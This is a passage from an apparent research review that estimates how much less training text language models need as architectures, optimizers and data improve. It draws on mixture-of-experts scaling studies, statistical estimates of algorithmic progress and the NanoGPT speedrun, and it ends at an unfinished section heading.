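A chip's memory can limit how many parameters a model stores, so Ludziejewski and colleagues compared models that all stored 1.1 billion parameters and used the same training compute. A mixture with 4 experts had 426 million active parameters, so it could process about 2.6 times as many tokens as the dense model with the same compute. Both this mixture and one with 2 experts reached a lower loss than the dense model.

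That result depended on the extra text. By their formula, the mixture with 4 experts needs about 45 billion tokens to match the loss the dense model reaches after 20 billion, a token saving of 0.44, although it uses about 12% less compute. Their rule of thumb for developers is that a mixture with up to 8 experts beats a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on the dense model's number of tokens multiplied by the number of experts. They call this rule conservative, but it assumes that the extra text is available.

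Sarkar and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer for larger models. If two mixtures each store 20 billion parameters, but one uses half of them for each token and the other uses 5%, the formula predicts that the sparser model needs about 1.9 times as much text to reach the loss that the other reaches after 20 billion tokens.

Xuyang Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, made the most extensive comparison at equal total parameters. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion, and tuned the shape of both the dense models and the mixtures. The mixtures used between 8.7% and 58% of their parameters per token. With total parameters and compute held equal, the best mixtures used about 20% and beat the dense models. A mixture that uses 20% can process up to about five times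 as many tokens as a dense model of the same total size for the same compute. Li and colleagues matched the amount of distinct text only by training the mixture on it more than once, so that comparison tests the effect of repeated text as well as architecture.

### What the cheapest mixture does with the saving

A developer who switches to a mixture-of-experts model can also change the number of active parameters. With a budget of 10^20 FLOP, the best dense model in the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues has 1.7 billion parameters and is trained on 9.7 billion tokens. The best mixture with 32 experts has 669 million active parameters and is trained on 24.9 billion tokens, which raises the ratio of tokens to active parameters from about 6 to 37. At 10^22 FLOP, the ratio rises from about 5 for the dense model to 11 for the mixture.

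Those mixtures use the whole budget and finish with a lower loss than the dense model. The next table instead shows the amount of text needed by the mixture that reaches the dense model's loss with the least compute.

| Dense model's compute | Dense model's tokens | Experts | Mixture's tokens | Compute-equivalent gain | Calculated token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 9.7 billion | 8 | 13.7 billion | 1.7 | 0.7 |
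| 10^20 FLOP | 9.7 billion | 32 | 17.1 billion | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 29 billion | 8 | 35 billion | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 29 billion | 32 | 39 billion | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 88 billion | 8 | 88 billion | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 88 billion | 32 | 88 billion | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The mixture-of-experts models all save compute by using fewer operations per token, but none of them needs fewer tokens. At lower compute budgets, they train for longer, which offsets some of the saving.

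The largest training run used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, so the last two rows extrapolate by a factor of 20. The absolute amounts of text are also doubtful, because the dense models' best ratio of about 5 tokens per parameter is well below the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. Extrapolating further, to 10^24 FLOP, turns the result into a saving by a factor of about 1.4 for 8 experts, but this is some 2,000 times the compute of the largest run.

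The earlier formula by Krajewski and colleagues gives the opposite answer. For models with 1 billion active parameters, it recommends training the best mixture on 29 billion tokens and a dense model on about 44 billion. To match this mixture, a dense model would need 5.6 times as many tokens and about 19 times as much compute. The later study deserves more weight because it trained much larger active networks and many more models, and included dense models throughout the range.

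Results from 2026 also suggest that compute-optimal mixtures use more text. Sarkar and colleagues found that at every compute budget, a sparser mixture should have more total parameters and fewer active ones, which lets the same budget cover more tokens. The predicted loss kept falling up to the sparsest models they tested, with about 98% of parameters inactive for each token. When hardware limits are included, a less sparse model can do better, because very sparse models leave chips idle while they wait for data. For a cluster of four machines running for five days, a less sparse model had a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest one.

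Actual training runs fit the same pattern. OLMoE-1B-7B trained on 5.1 trillion tokens, or nearly 4,000 per active parameter, while the dense OLMo model with the same number of active parameters trained on about 2 trillion. *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) notes that developers typically train mixture-of-experts models for more steps so that every expert gets enough use. Developers may also choose a long run for commercial reasons, so OLMoE's ratio doesn't show how many tokens its architecture needed.

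### Why a fixed gain of 2 is a poor guide to tokens

Gundlach and colleagues did not train any mixture-of-experts models in their experiments on algorithmic progress. They took a compute-equivalent gain of at most 2 over dense transformers from earlier studies and treat it as a constant factor of 2. Of those studies, one concerns image models, Li's compares models with equal total parameters, and OLMoE's compares models with equal active parameters. Gundlach and colleagues discount OLMoE's larger gain because the experiment did not let each architecture use its best size for a given amount of compute. That objection is fair for a compute estimate, but a comparison at equal active size is the right one for measuring how much text the experts can save.

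The same twofold compute gain can come with very different token savings. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) trained every model on 300 billion tokens. According to Muennighoff and colleagues, its mixtures matched dense models with 2 to 4 times less compute. Since the mixtures read as much text as the dense models, they saved no tokens, and the whole compute gain must have come from using fewer operations per token. It would be wrong to conclude from that gain that they needed 2 to 4 times less text.

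At equal active parameters, a twofold compute gain is also a twofold token saving. With many experts and long training runs, the true saving can be twice as large. Taking the square root of the compute gain, which gives a token saving of 1.4 times, isn't a safe compromise here because experts change the best ratio of tokens to parameters.

In the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the compute gain from 8 experts rises only from 1.7 to 1.9 between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, so a constant of 2 describes it fairly well. Over the same range, the mixture goes from needing about 40% more text than the dense model to needing the same amount.

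## What do statistical estimates of algorithmic progress say about tokens and compute?

The experiments above compare a few designs at a time. To estimate how much training methods have improved overall, researchers usually collect published results from many years, calculate how much of the fall in loss came from larger models and more text, and count the rest as algorithmic progress. In the best-known estimate of this kind, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Taken literally, its coefficients imply that over 90% of that gain came from models needing less text to reach the same loss, but an estimate that attributes little of the gain to this would fit the data almost as well.

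### How the estimate works

Ho and colleagues gathered perplexities for about 400 language models on three standard test sets. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank is a small corpus of mostly newspaper text. For 231 of these models, they also had the publication date, parameter count and training set size. The main analysis keeps at most three models per paper, so that papers reporting many similar models don't distort the result.

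They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both terms shrink with time. With their estimates filled in, and t standing for years, it reads

L = A × e^(−0.004t) / N^0.068 + B × e^(−0.036t) / D^0.040

A and B differ between test sets. The formula has no constant for the unpredictable part of the text, because the data were too noisy to estimate one. D is the size of the training set, counting text that a model reads several times only once, which suits a study of how much text models need.

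With model size and the training set unchanged, algorithmic progress lowers the data term by about 3.5% a year. Doubling the text lowers it by only 2.7%, so effective data doubles every (0.040 / 0.036) × ln 2 = 0.77 years, or about 9 months. The same calculation for effective parameters, (0.068 / 0.004) × ln 2, gives a doubling time of almost 12 years.

Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data can be added. Effective data grows at a rate of 0.90 a year and effective parameters at 0.06, so data accounts for 94% of the total. Together they halve the compute needed every 8.7 months. Ho and colleagues' published figure is 8.4 months, the median after refitting the formula to random resamples of the models, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The preprint's abstract rounds these figures to 8 months and 5 to 14 months. The version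 published at the NeurIPS conference gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which is wider despite the lower confidence level.

Small differences in the halving time lead to large differences in the estimated gain. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months gives a 30-fold gain, 8 months gives about a 12,000-fold gain, and 2 months gives an implausibly large one. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but they caution that no pair of models in their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

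A cruder check, which compares models with about the same perplexity, supports the general pace. The compute used to roughly match GPT-2's perplexity halved every 6 months. The halving time was 7 months for Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, and 15 months for Megatron-LM.

The yearly rates describe how loss changes for a given N and D, so they also leave out the important gains from balancing the two better. Ho and colleagues separately estimate that moving from the balance Kaplan and colleagues recommended to Chinchilla's cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at GPT-2's scale and 4 at that of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM was trained on 1.44 tokens per parameter. A model trained with a quarter of PaLM's compute at 20 tokens per parameter would need nearly twice as much text as PaLM used.

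### Why the split between text and parameters is unreliable

Taken at face value, a growth rate of 0.90 a year compounds to a 20,000-fold gain in effective data over the dataset's eleven years, compared with about 2-fold for effective parameters. No comparison of neural architectures in the earlier sections shows a token saving close to that size.

Neither yearly rate is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the data term's rate runs from −0.002 to 0.080, which includes zero, or no progress in the use of text. The interval for the parameter term's rate runs from −0.058 to 0.032. At the upper end, effective parameters would double about every 18 months instead of every 12 years.

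The combined rate is estimated much more precisely because the errors in the two rates offset each other. Newer models in the dataset have lower losses than expected from their size and training text, and either term can shrink to account for this. In the resampled fits, when one rate was high, the other was low or negative, but their sum was positive in 95.2% of cases.

Ho and colleagues refitted the formula several times to test the halving time, and their coefficients also show how the split changes between fits. The figures below use the point estimates from each fit, so the halving times differ slightly from the published medians.

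| Version of the fit | Compute needed halves every | Effective data | Effective parameters | Share of the gain on the text side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.7 months | doubles every 9 months | double every 12 years | 94% |
| With a floor on the loss | 9.1 months | doubles every 10 months | double every 6 years | 87% |
| Allowing for similarity between models from one paper | 9.7 months | doubles every 16 months | double every 2 years | 60% |
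| With a separate factor for transformers | 5.7 months | doubles every 4 months | halve every 19 months | 130% |
| Counting repeated text each time | 3.2 months | doubles every 3 months | halve every 16 months | 120% |

In the last two rows, newer methods use parameters steadily less well but make up for it by using text even better, which is hard to believe. The last row's short halving time is also unreliable. The median rose from 3.5 months to 9.1 when Ho and colleagues assumed one pass for the models whose number of passes was unknown, instead of dropping about 90 of them. The split is, if anything, more sensitive to the fitting set-up than Epoch AI conceded.

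A more direct test is to allow progress in only one of the two terms and see whether predictions get worse. Ho and colleagues did this by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing model's loss. The table gives the average squared error for the best setting of each version.

| What improves with time | Separate A and B for each test set | Same A and B for all test sets |
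|---|---|---|
| Use of text and of parameters | 0.0486 | 0.0523 |
| Use of text only | 0.0487 | 0.0537 |
| Use of parameters only | 0.0493 | 0.0522 |
| Neither | 0.0631 | not tested |

A formula that allows no progress predicts clearly worse than those that do, so something did improve. But in the first column the text-only version's error is only 0.0006 lower than the parameters-only version's, and in the second column the order reverses. Adjusting the strength of the penalty that keeps the coefficients small changes the main version's error by 0.0019, about three times the 0.0006 gap. All the versions that allow progress have a typical error of around 0.22 in loss, about as much as two years of estimated progress.

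Ho and colleagues also tried a version in which progress changed only the exponents, but it predicted no better than the version with no progress, and they concluded that such changes had been negligible. Experiments with LSTMs and transformers by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise. In their reconstruction, two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88% of the gain from 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. The two findings may be compatible. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so a benefit that depends on compute can look like steady progress over time.

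### Better text or better use of it

Even a precise estimate of effective data would not show how much less text a better architecture needs. Suppose one developer filters a corpus so that a model learns twice as much from each token, and another invents an architecture that learns twice as much from each unfiltered token. Both changes double effective data. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't distinguish these cases and that their measured savings include both.

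The test sets make this a serious problem. In one reimplementation of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training mix cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, with the same architecture and number of tokens. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, so changing the mix lowered it about as much as nearly four years of progress would.

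The direction of the overall error is uncertain. Many early models trained only on the benchmark's own training text, which closely resembles the test. Later models trained mostly on general web text, a disadvantage that would make progress look slower. Some corpora then added Wikipedia, which would make progress look faster. Separating the effects of data and architecture requires training old and new architectures on both old and new text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did this at small scale and credited a 12-fold gain to data and a 3.7-fold gain to models.

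Changes in measurement can also look like better use of text. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered one LSTM's perplexity by about 30% with no other change. Ho and colleagues found that adding a term for vocabulary size left the halving time at 8.0 months, but most models in the dataset that share a test set also have similar vocabularies, so the term could account for little. Using results from other studies, they also calculated that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10–60% as large as the drop from the algorithmic progress they measured.

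### Shares of the improvement between particular models

The halving time describes progress as a saving in compute. Ho and colleagues also took pairs of well-known models and used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit among factors that act together, to divide up the fall in predicted perplexity from the older model to the newer one. The method starts from the older model, switches each factor to its newer value in turn, and records how far predicted perplexity falls each time. Each factor's share depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders (24 for four factors).

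| Comparison | More parameters | More text | Better use of parameters | Better use of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 12.7% | 46.5% | 4.9% | 35.9% |
| LSTM (2016) to transformer (2018) | 79.3% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 18.1% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 (2021) | 56.8% | 35.9% | 0.8% | 6.4% |

Across all the pairs of models they examined, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms. From the 2018 transformer to GPT-3, additional text contributed more than five times as much to the improvement as better use of text.

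The formula behind the table assigns the same yearly progress to every model, whatever its architecture, so the middle row does not measure how much the transformer improved the use of text. The 18.1% reflects the time between the two publications and would be the same if the 2018 model had been another LSTM with the same number of parameters and amount of text. The last two columns also depend on the unreliable split, which is why better use of text gets about 7 to 8 times as much credit as better use of parameters in every row.

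To estimate the transformer's own contribution, Ho and colleagues added a factor that multiplies the loss of every transformer by the same amount. Using 103 transformers and 127 other models, they found that the architecture lowered the reducible loss by 4.6% (95% interval 3.0% to 7.0%). That is a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7). The compute interval is wide because the exponents in the formula are small, which means that loss falls very slowly as compute grows, so a small error in the loss corresponds to a large factor in compute.

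If both architectures use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the square root of 7.2 gives a token saving of about 2.7 times, with a range of 1.8 to 6.8. The central figure is near the top of the 1.3 to 3 range found in most experiments that trained both architectures on the same text. The agreement is encouraging, but the factor multiplies the parameter and data terms equally, so the assumption that the transformer helps both is built in. It also applies the same percentage at every scale and doesn't control for context length, which affects the size of the transformer's lead.

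### Why image models gave the opposite split

The method for language models grew out of an earlier study of image classification by two members of the same team, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022). They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is almost the same pace as in language, but they found that most of the progress let researchers use less compute rather than less data.

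Part of this contrast comes from how the two studies define their terms. The vision study separates compute from data, while the language study separates parameters from data and multiplies the two to get compute. In the language study, a method that needs half the text therefore counts as needing half the compute, so a finding that 94% of progress was on the text side does not mean that only 6% saved compute.

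The benchmark probably matters too. ImageNet, which Erdil and Besiroglu used, comes with a standard set of training images, and researchers competing on it had little reason to use fewer. Language models have no standard corpus, so the amount and quality of their training text vary far more. We can learn little from either result about how a language model's architecture affects the amount of text it needs.

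### Do better methods lead developers to use less text?

Ho and colleagues assume that every model published in a given year benefits equally from algorithmic progress. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some laboratories have better methods than others, and that a laboratory can choose how much text to use after seeing how well its methods work. This can bias the estimate even with an unlimited number of models.

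If two laboratories reach the same loss in the same year, one with better methods and the other with ten times as much text, a statistical fit without information about their methods will show no benefit from the extra text, so its estimate of the data exponent will be too low. Because corpora also grew over the years, the fit then attributes to the passage of time some of the fall in loss that came from extra text. The estimated growth of effective data is the time coefficient divided by the data exponent, so both errors inflate it.

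The bias reverses if the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most text. Whitfill considers this plausible, because laboratories that are good at building large corpora may also be good at designing algorithms, but says the direction of the bias is hard to know in advance.

Whitfill used simulations to measure how large the bias could be, keeping the real dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' collection. In the simulations, true progress in the use of data was 45% a year, about half of what Ho and colleagues found. The estimate averaged 93% when better methods went with less text (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with more text (a correlation of 0.5). A true doubling time of 18 months could therefore appear as 9 months or as more than 4 years. These figures depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

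The data exponent is the best clue to the direction of the bias. It is 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla experiments, which this kind of selection could not affect because they kept the methods the same, and 0.040 in Ho and colleagues' estimate. As a first pass, Whitfill concludes that Ho and colleagues' estimate may overstate progress by a factor of about nine, but warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

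Much of the gap probably arises because the Chinchilla formula has a floor on the loss and Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't. The same improvement is a smaller fraction of the total loss than of the loss above a floor, so a formula without a floor gives a lower exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a law without a floor, using controlled experiments, and got a data exponent of 0.095. Compared with that, Ho and colleagues' exponent is lower by a factor of 2.4 rather than nine. Ho and colleagues did test a version with a floor and got the same exponents, but the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was zero, so adding it could hardly have changed them. They suspect instead that their data included too few very small or very large models, since around 80% of those with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP.

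The estimated token saving depends heavily on the choice of exponent. If the data term falls by 0.036 a year, effective data grows over eleven years by 20,000-fold with an exponent of 0.040, about 65-fold with 0.095 and 3-fold with 0.37. The last two figures combine exponents from one study with a yearly rate from another, so they are not alternative estimates of progress, but they show that the 20,000-fold figure comes almost entirely from dividing by a very small exponent.

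More published results would not remove this bias, because developers would still have chosen how much text to use. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithm themselves. Failing that, researchers could look for an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their methods.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's losses

Ho and colleagues' data stop in 2023, and progress may have sped up since. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record as part of a proposal to use perplexity in shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a sevenfold acceleration in that record, which their fit dates to February 2026. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss on OpenAI's code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5,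 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. These losses are far below the Chinchilla formula's floor of 1.69 because the test text is different, so the formula can't be used to convert them into tokens.

OpenAI's chart also lacks the token counts needed to calculate a saving directly. It plots each model's loss against a date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help separate better methods from larger runs, but measuring a saving in text would also require each model's token and parameter counts. Kaplan answered OpenAI's post with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, also plotted over time.

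The acceleration could have come from larger training runs rather than faster improvement in methods. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as bringing together two years of research. On gw's account, larger runs could then follow quickly because so much unused compute was available. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If it is right, some of the drop in loss probably came from training on more text, not from needing less.

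In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the loss was nearly flat before 2026, hardly changing in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but that OpenAI switched to a different vocabulary with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some real progress in those years and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

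Results on a test made of code also depend on how much code the models trained on, just as the WikiText results depended on how much Wikipedia they trained on. Raschka suggests that some of the gains in pretraining may come from decisions such as how much code to include. Including more code could lower the loss on OpenAI's sample without changing the architecture or the number of tokens.

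## What happens when old and new training methods are rerun side by side?

In three projects, researchers have trained old and new methods under matched conditions, so that improvements in the text aren't mistaken for improvements in the method. Their results suggest that better methods reduced the text needed by a factor of perhaps 40 to 60 between 2012 and 2023 at large budgets, though most of that is extrapolation. In small models, public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 cut it by about half, and a speed contest cut it by a factor of 14 or more. One of the best-known reductions in compute required more text, because it came from training smaller models on three to six times as much.

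### Rebuilding the progress from 2012 to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues used their experiments with LSTMs and transformers to reconstruct progress from 2012 to 2023 one change at a time. They extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the budget of a notable model in 2023. They then added a calculated gain from better balancing model size against the amount of text, and a factor of 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts. The total is a compute-equivalent gain of 3,360. Commentators often quote 6,930, the figure from the paper's first version.

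| Change | Compute-equivalent gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's balance of size and text | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and refinements to the transformer | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes help more at larger budgets, and together they make up 88% of the total.

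These two rows have to be converted into tokens together, because the reconstruction starts with an LSTM and ends with a transformer, both with the compute-optimal balance, and uses Kaplan's balance only in between. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about the same for both architectures, the token saving is the square root of the rows' combined gain of about 1,300, so the transformer needs about 36 times fewer tokens. The last row adds little. The total token saving is about 41 times if mixture-of-experts models save no text, as those that need the least compute usually don't, and 58 times (the square root of 3,360) if they save text in the usual proportion.

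Developers who only ever had small budgets would have seen much less of this saving. Gundlach and colleagues put the total compute gain at about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which would mean 4.5 times fewer tokens. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, or about 12 times fewer tokens.

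The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues extrapolated for the same period. Gundlach and colleagues left out improvements in text and tokenizers because they found the existing estimates too uncertain. Those estimates are at most 3 for text and 1.7 for tokenizers, and including both could close most of the gap. The factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts may also be too low, since Forethought points to one study that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP.

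### How much the total depends on one exponent

The 2023 compute budget is roughly 100,000 times larger than that of the biggest runs in these experiments, so a small error in the slope of either curve greatly changes the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the gap between the two exponents 25% narrower or wider while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which corresponds to 22 to 190 times fewer tokens.

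They also tried changing the exponent while keeping the formula's coefficient fixed, and got values from 17 to 2.16 million. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent alone moves the curve away from the losses they measured, so most of those alternatives don't fit the experiment. The narrower range is a better estimate of the uncertainty, but it still leaves the token saving known only to within a factor of about three in either direction.

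In nearly all of these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still supply most of the gain.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the model chosen for comparison

Suppose developers train the same mixture-of-experts design every year, on a budget that grows about fourfold each time. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the design has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 over a dense transformer every year, so progress measured against that baseline is zero. The design's gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as the budget grows.

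In the second comparison, nobody has improved the method, and each year's model trains on more text than the last. Yet at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the comparison would appear to show a token saving that grows by 28% a year. That growing saving is irrelevant to someone planning the next training run, because the realistic alternative is last year's transformer, not an enormous LSTM.

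The choice of reference model matters less when all the changes help equally at every scale. Each new method then improves on its predecessor by the same amount at any budget, and the rate of progress is the same from any starting point. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a long-run trend measured against an old model does not guarantee progress over current models.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

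Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web pages, while Patel and Han also varied the text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a public corpus and a published recipe (an architecture with its optimizer and training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora range from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to pick out text that improves a model.

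The researchers trained models with combinations of old and new training methods at budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, using the same vocabulary and context length throughout, and looked for the best model size at each budget. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens.

Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss on a fixed text would favor whichever corpus resembled it most. At 10^19 FLOP, they attribute a compute-equivalent gain of 3.7 to better recipes and 12.0 to better text.

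At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the change in recipes therefore reduces the number of tokens by a factor of 1.9, and the change in text reduces it by a factor of 3.5. The second figure counts only the tokens a model trains on. A developer who filters text has to collect more than that, because the filter discards some of it.

The gains from better recipes and better text also overlap. Multiplied together, they would reduce the compute needed 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 text directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text, they found a compute gain of 1.57 times a year. That is only about 15-fold over six years, or 3.9 times fewer tokens. They describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a text effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but effects can add up in scores without multiplying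 in compute.

### Noise, and what changes at larger scale

Some of the intermediate results look wrong. The GPT-NeoX recipe beat the older GPT-2 recipe at smaller budgets but did worse at 10^19 FLOP, even though its loss on held-out text was lower. Patel and Han attribute this to benchmark noise. They used at least three random starts for each point on their scaling curves, but only one for each combination of the seven recipes and seven corpora. They also warn that their error bars understate the uncertainty about recipes, because they tuned little beyond the learning rate.

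The Pile, which contains many scientific papers, patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the earlier OpenWebText. Patel and Han find this unsurprising, since OLMES consists of questions in ordinary English prose. A benchmark of programming problems would probably have ranked the corpora differently. So the factor of 12 measures how well newer text prepares a small model for this kind of test, and may not hold for others.

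Other estimates of the gain from better text are lower. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of corpora at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web collections differed by at most a factor of 3 in the compute they required, though its makers claimed a tenfold gain for their own new corpus. In his post *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach guesses that better text has brought a gain of 2 to 4 times since GPT-2. Recent copies of GPT-2 match its benchmark scores with far fewer tokens, but part of the saving comes from avoiding the repeated passes OpenAI made through a small corpus to train the original.

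Patel and Han expect the balance between recipes and text to shift in larger models. Low-quality text harms small models more because they have little capacity. A large model can absorb more text, and if its developer filters too strictly, it has to train on what remains dozens of times. They suspect that a larger corpus of lower average quality would then do better.

Their recipe figure also leaves out that recent architectures make very large training runs possible, which Patel and Han think may be the architectures' main value.

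### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closer than either of these projects to measuring a token saving directly. Entrants train a small model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The rules, which Jordan (2024) set in *Modded-NanoGPT*, forbid changes to the training and test text. The model can use at most about 124 million parameters for each token, the size of the smallest GPT-2. Because the model size and target loss are nearly fixed, most of any saving in compute has to come from training on fewer tokens.

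| Version | Training time | Tokens | Token saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, May 2024 | 45 minutes | 10 billion | 1 |
| Autumn 2024 | under 20 minutes | 2.67 billion | 3.7 |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 0.73 billion | 14 |
| Latest record, 2026 | 77.5 seconds | about 0.3 billion (estimate) | about 30 (estimate) |

The latest time comes from BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, which reports that an AI system took 2.2 seconds off the best human time. The token count in that row is a calculation based on Gundlach's post, which estimates that nearly all the time saved over the contest came from doing less computation, and that faster code and hardware use contributed only a factor of about 1.1. A 35-fold cut in time therefore means about 32 times less computation. If each token took as much computation as before, the number of tokens fell by the same factor. The actual drop in tokens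 may be smaller, because entrants also reduced the computation per token, for example by dropping an attention layer.

Extra capacity alone could not explain a 30-fold saving in training text, because the Chinchilla formula limits the saving from capacity to a factor of about 14 for a model of this size. The rest would have to come from learning more from each token.

Some entries have extra capacity, though, because they store additional tables with a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. At GPT-2's width of 768, each table holds about 39 million parameters, but the model looks up only one of its rows per token. The stored model can therefore grow despite the limit on active parameters, and part of the saving resembles that of a mixture-of-experts.

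The rules also let entrants change which text they use and in what order. One later improvement, described in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, gives each chip the first 2,048 tokens of at least 16 different documents at every step. The model sees more variety per step but skips the rest of any longer document, so the number of tokens processed falls further than the amount of text the entrant needs to have.

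### How fast, and from what kind of change

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. By the end of that period, the record was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than the baseline. Over those 22 months, this would be a gain of more than sixfold a year. Gundlach's post gives 1.6-fold a year because it uses the baseline to represent the methods of 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and spreads the reduction in compute over seven years.

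The longer period is the better choice, because much of the early progress was catching up with existing work. METR traced each idea to its source and found that techniques taken directly from existing papers and software gave a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work gave 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest gave 1.6. At a fixed model size, a 1.6-fold yearly gain in compute is roughly the same gain in tokens.

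The post notes that Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction gives almost the same yearly rate, 1.58, for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. The agreement is partly luck, because the reconstruction includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the speedrun does not. For 2019 to 2023, the years both cover, the reconstruction gives a total gain of 2.85 and the speedrun's rate gives 6.8.

According to the post, architecture contributed more than any other kind of change. For this analysis, an AI model assigned each record to a single category, even when the record combined several changes. *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), by Rupesh Srivastava (flukeskywalker), separates the effect of architecture from that of other changes more cleanly. Srivastava rebuilt the contest's code with only standard modern components, such as rotary position encoding and normalized queries and keys, and trained the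 resulting model with two different optimizers.

With the usual optimizer, AdamW, the modern model reached the target in 10 minutes 15 seconds, 4.4 times faster than the original baseline. With Muon, an optimizer developed for the speedrun, it took 6 minutes 7 seconds, which is 1.7 times faster still. The 3-minute record was twice as fast as that, thanks to less common additions such as the extra vocabulary tables. On a logarithmic scale, the optimizer therefore accounts for about a fifth of the improvement up to January 2025. Most of the rest comes from architecture, along with better settings and some faster code.

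Muon's contribution, measured in tokens, is similar. At each step an optimizer works out a change to every weight matrix, and the change is usually much larger in some directions than in others. Muon evens out the sizes, which speeds up the directions that would otherwise change slowly. Jordan credits it with about 1.5 times better sample efficiency. In the contest's separate track for optimizers, *Leaderboard* (2026) lists 5,625 training steps for AdamW and 3,500 for Muon, a factor of 1.6. In August 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect put the human record on that track at 2,600 steps. If every step uses the same number of tokens, AdamW needs 2.2 times as much text as the record run.

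This part of the saving may shrink in larger models. According to arxiviq's summary of *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, new optimizers beat a well-tuned AdamW by at most 1.4 times in small models and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. But METR notes that the developers of two frontier-scale models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted Muon.

### Why the speedrun saved more than the published recipes

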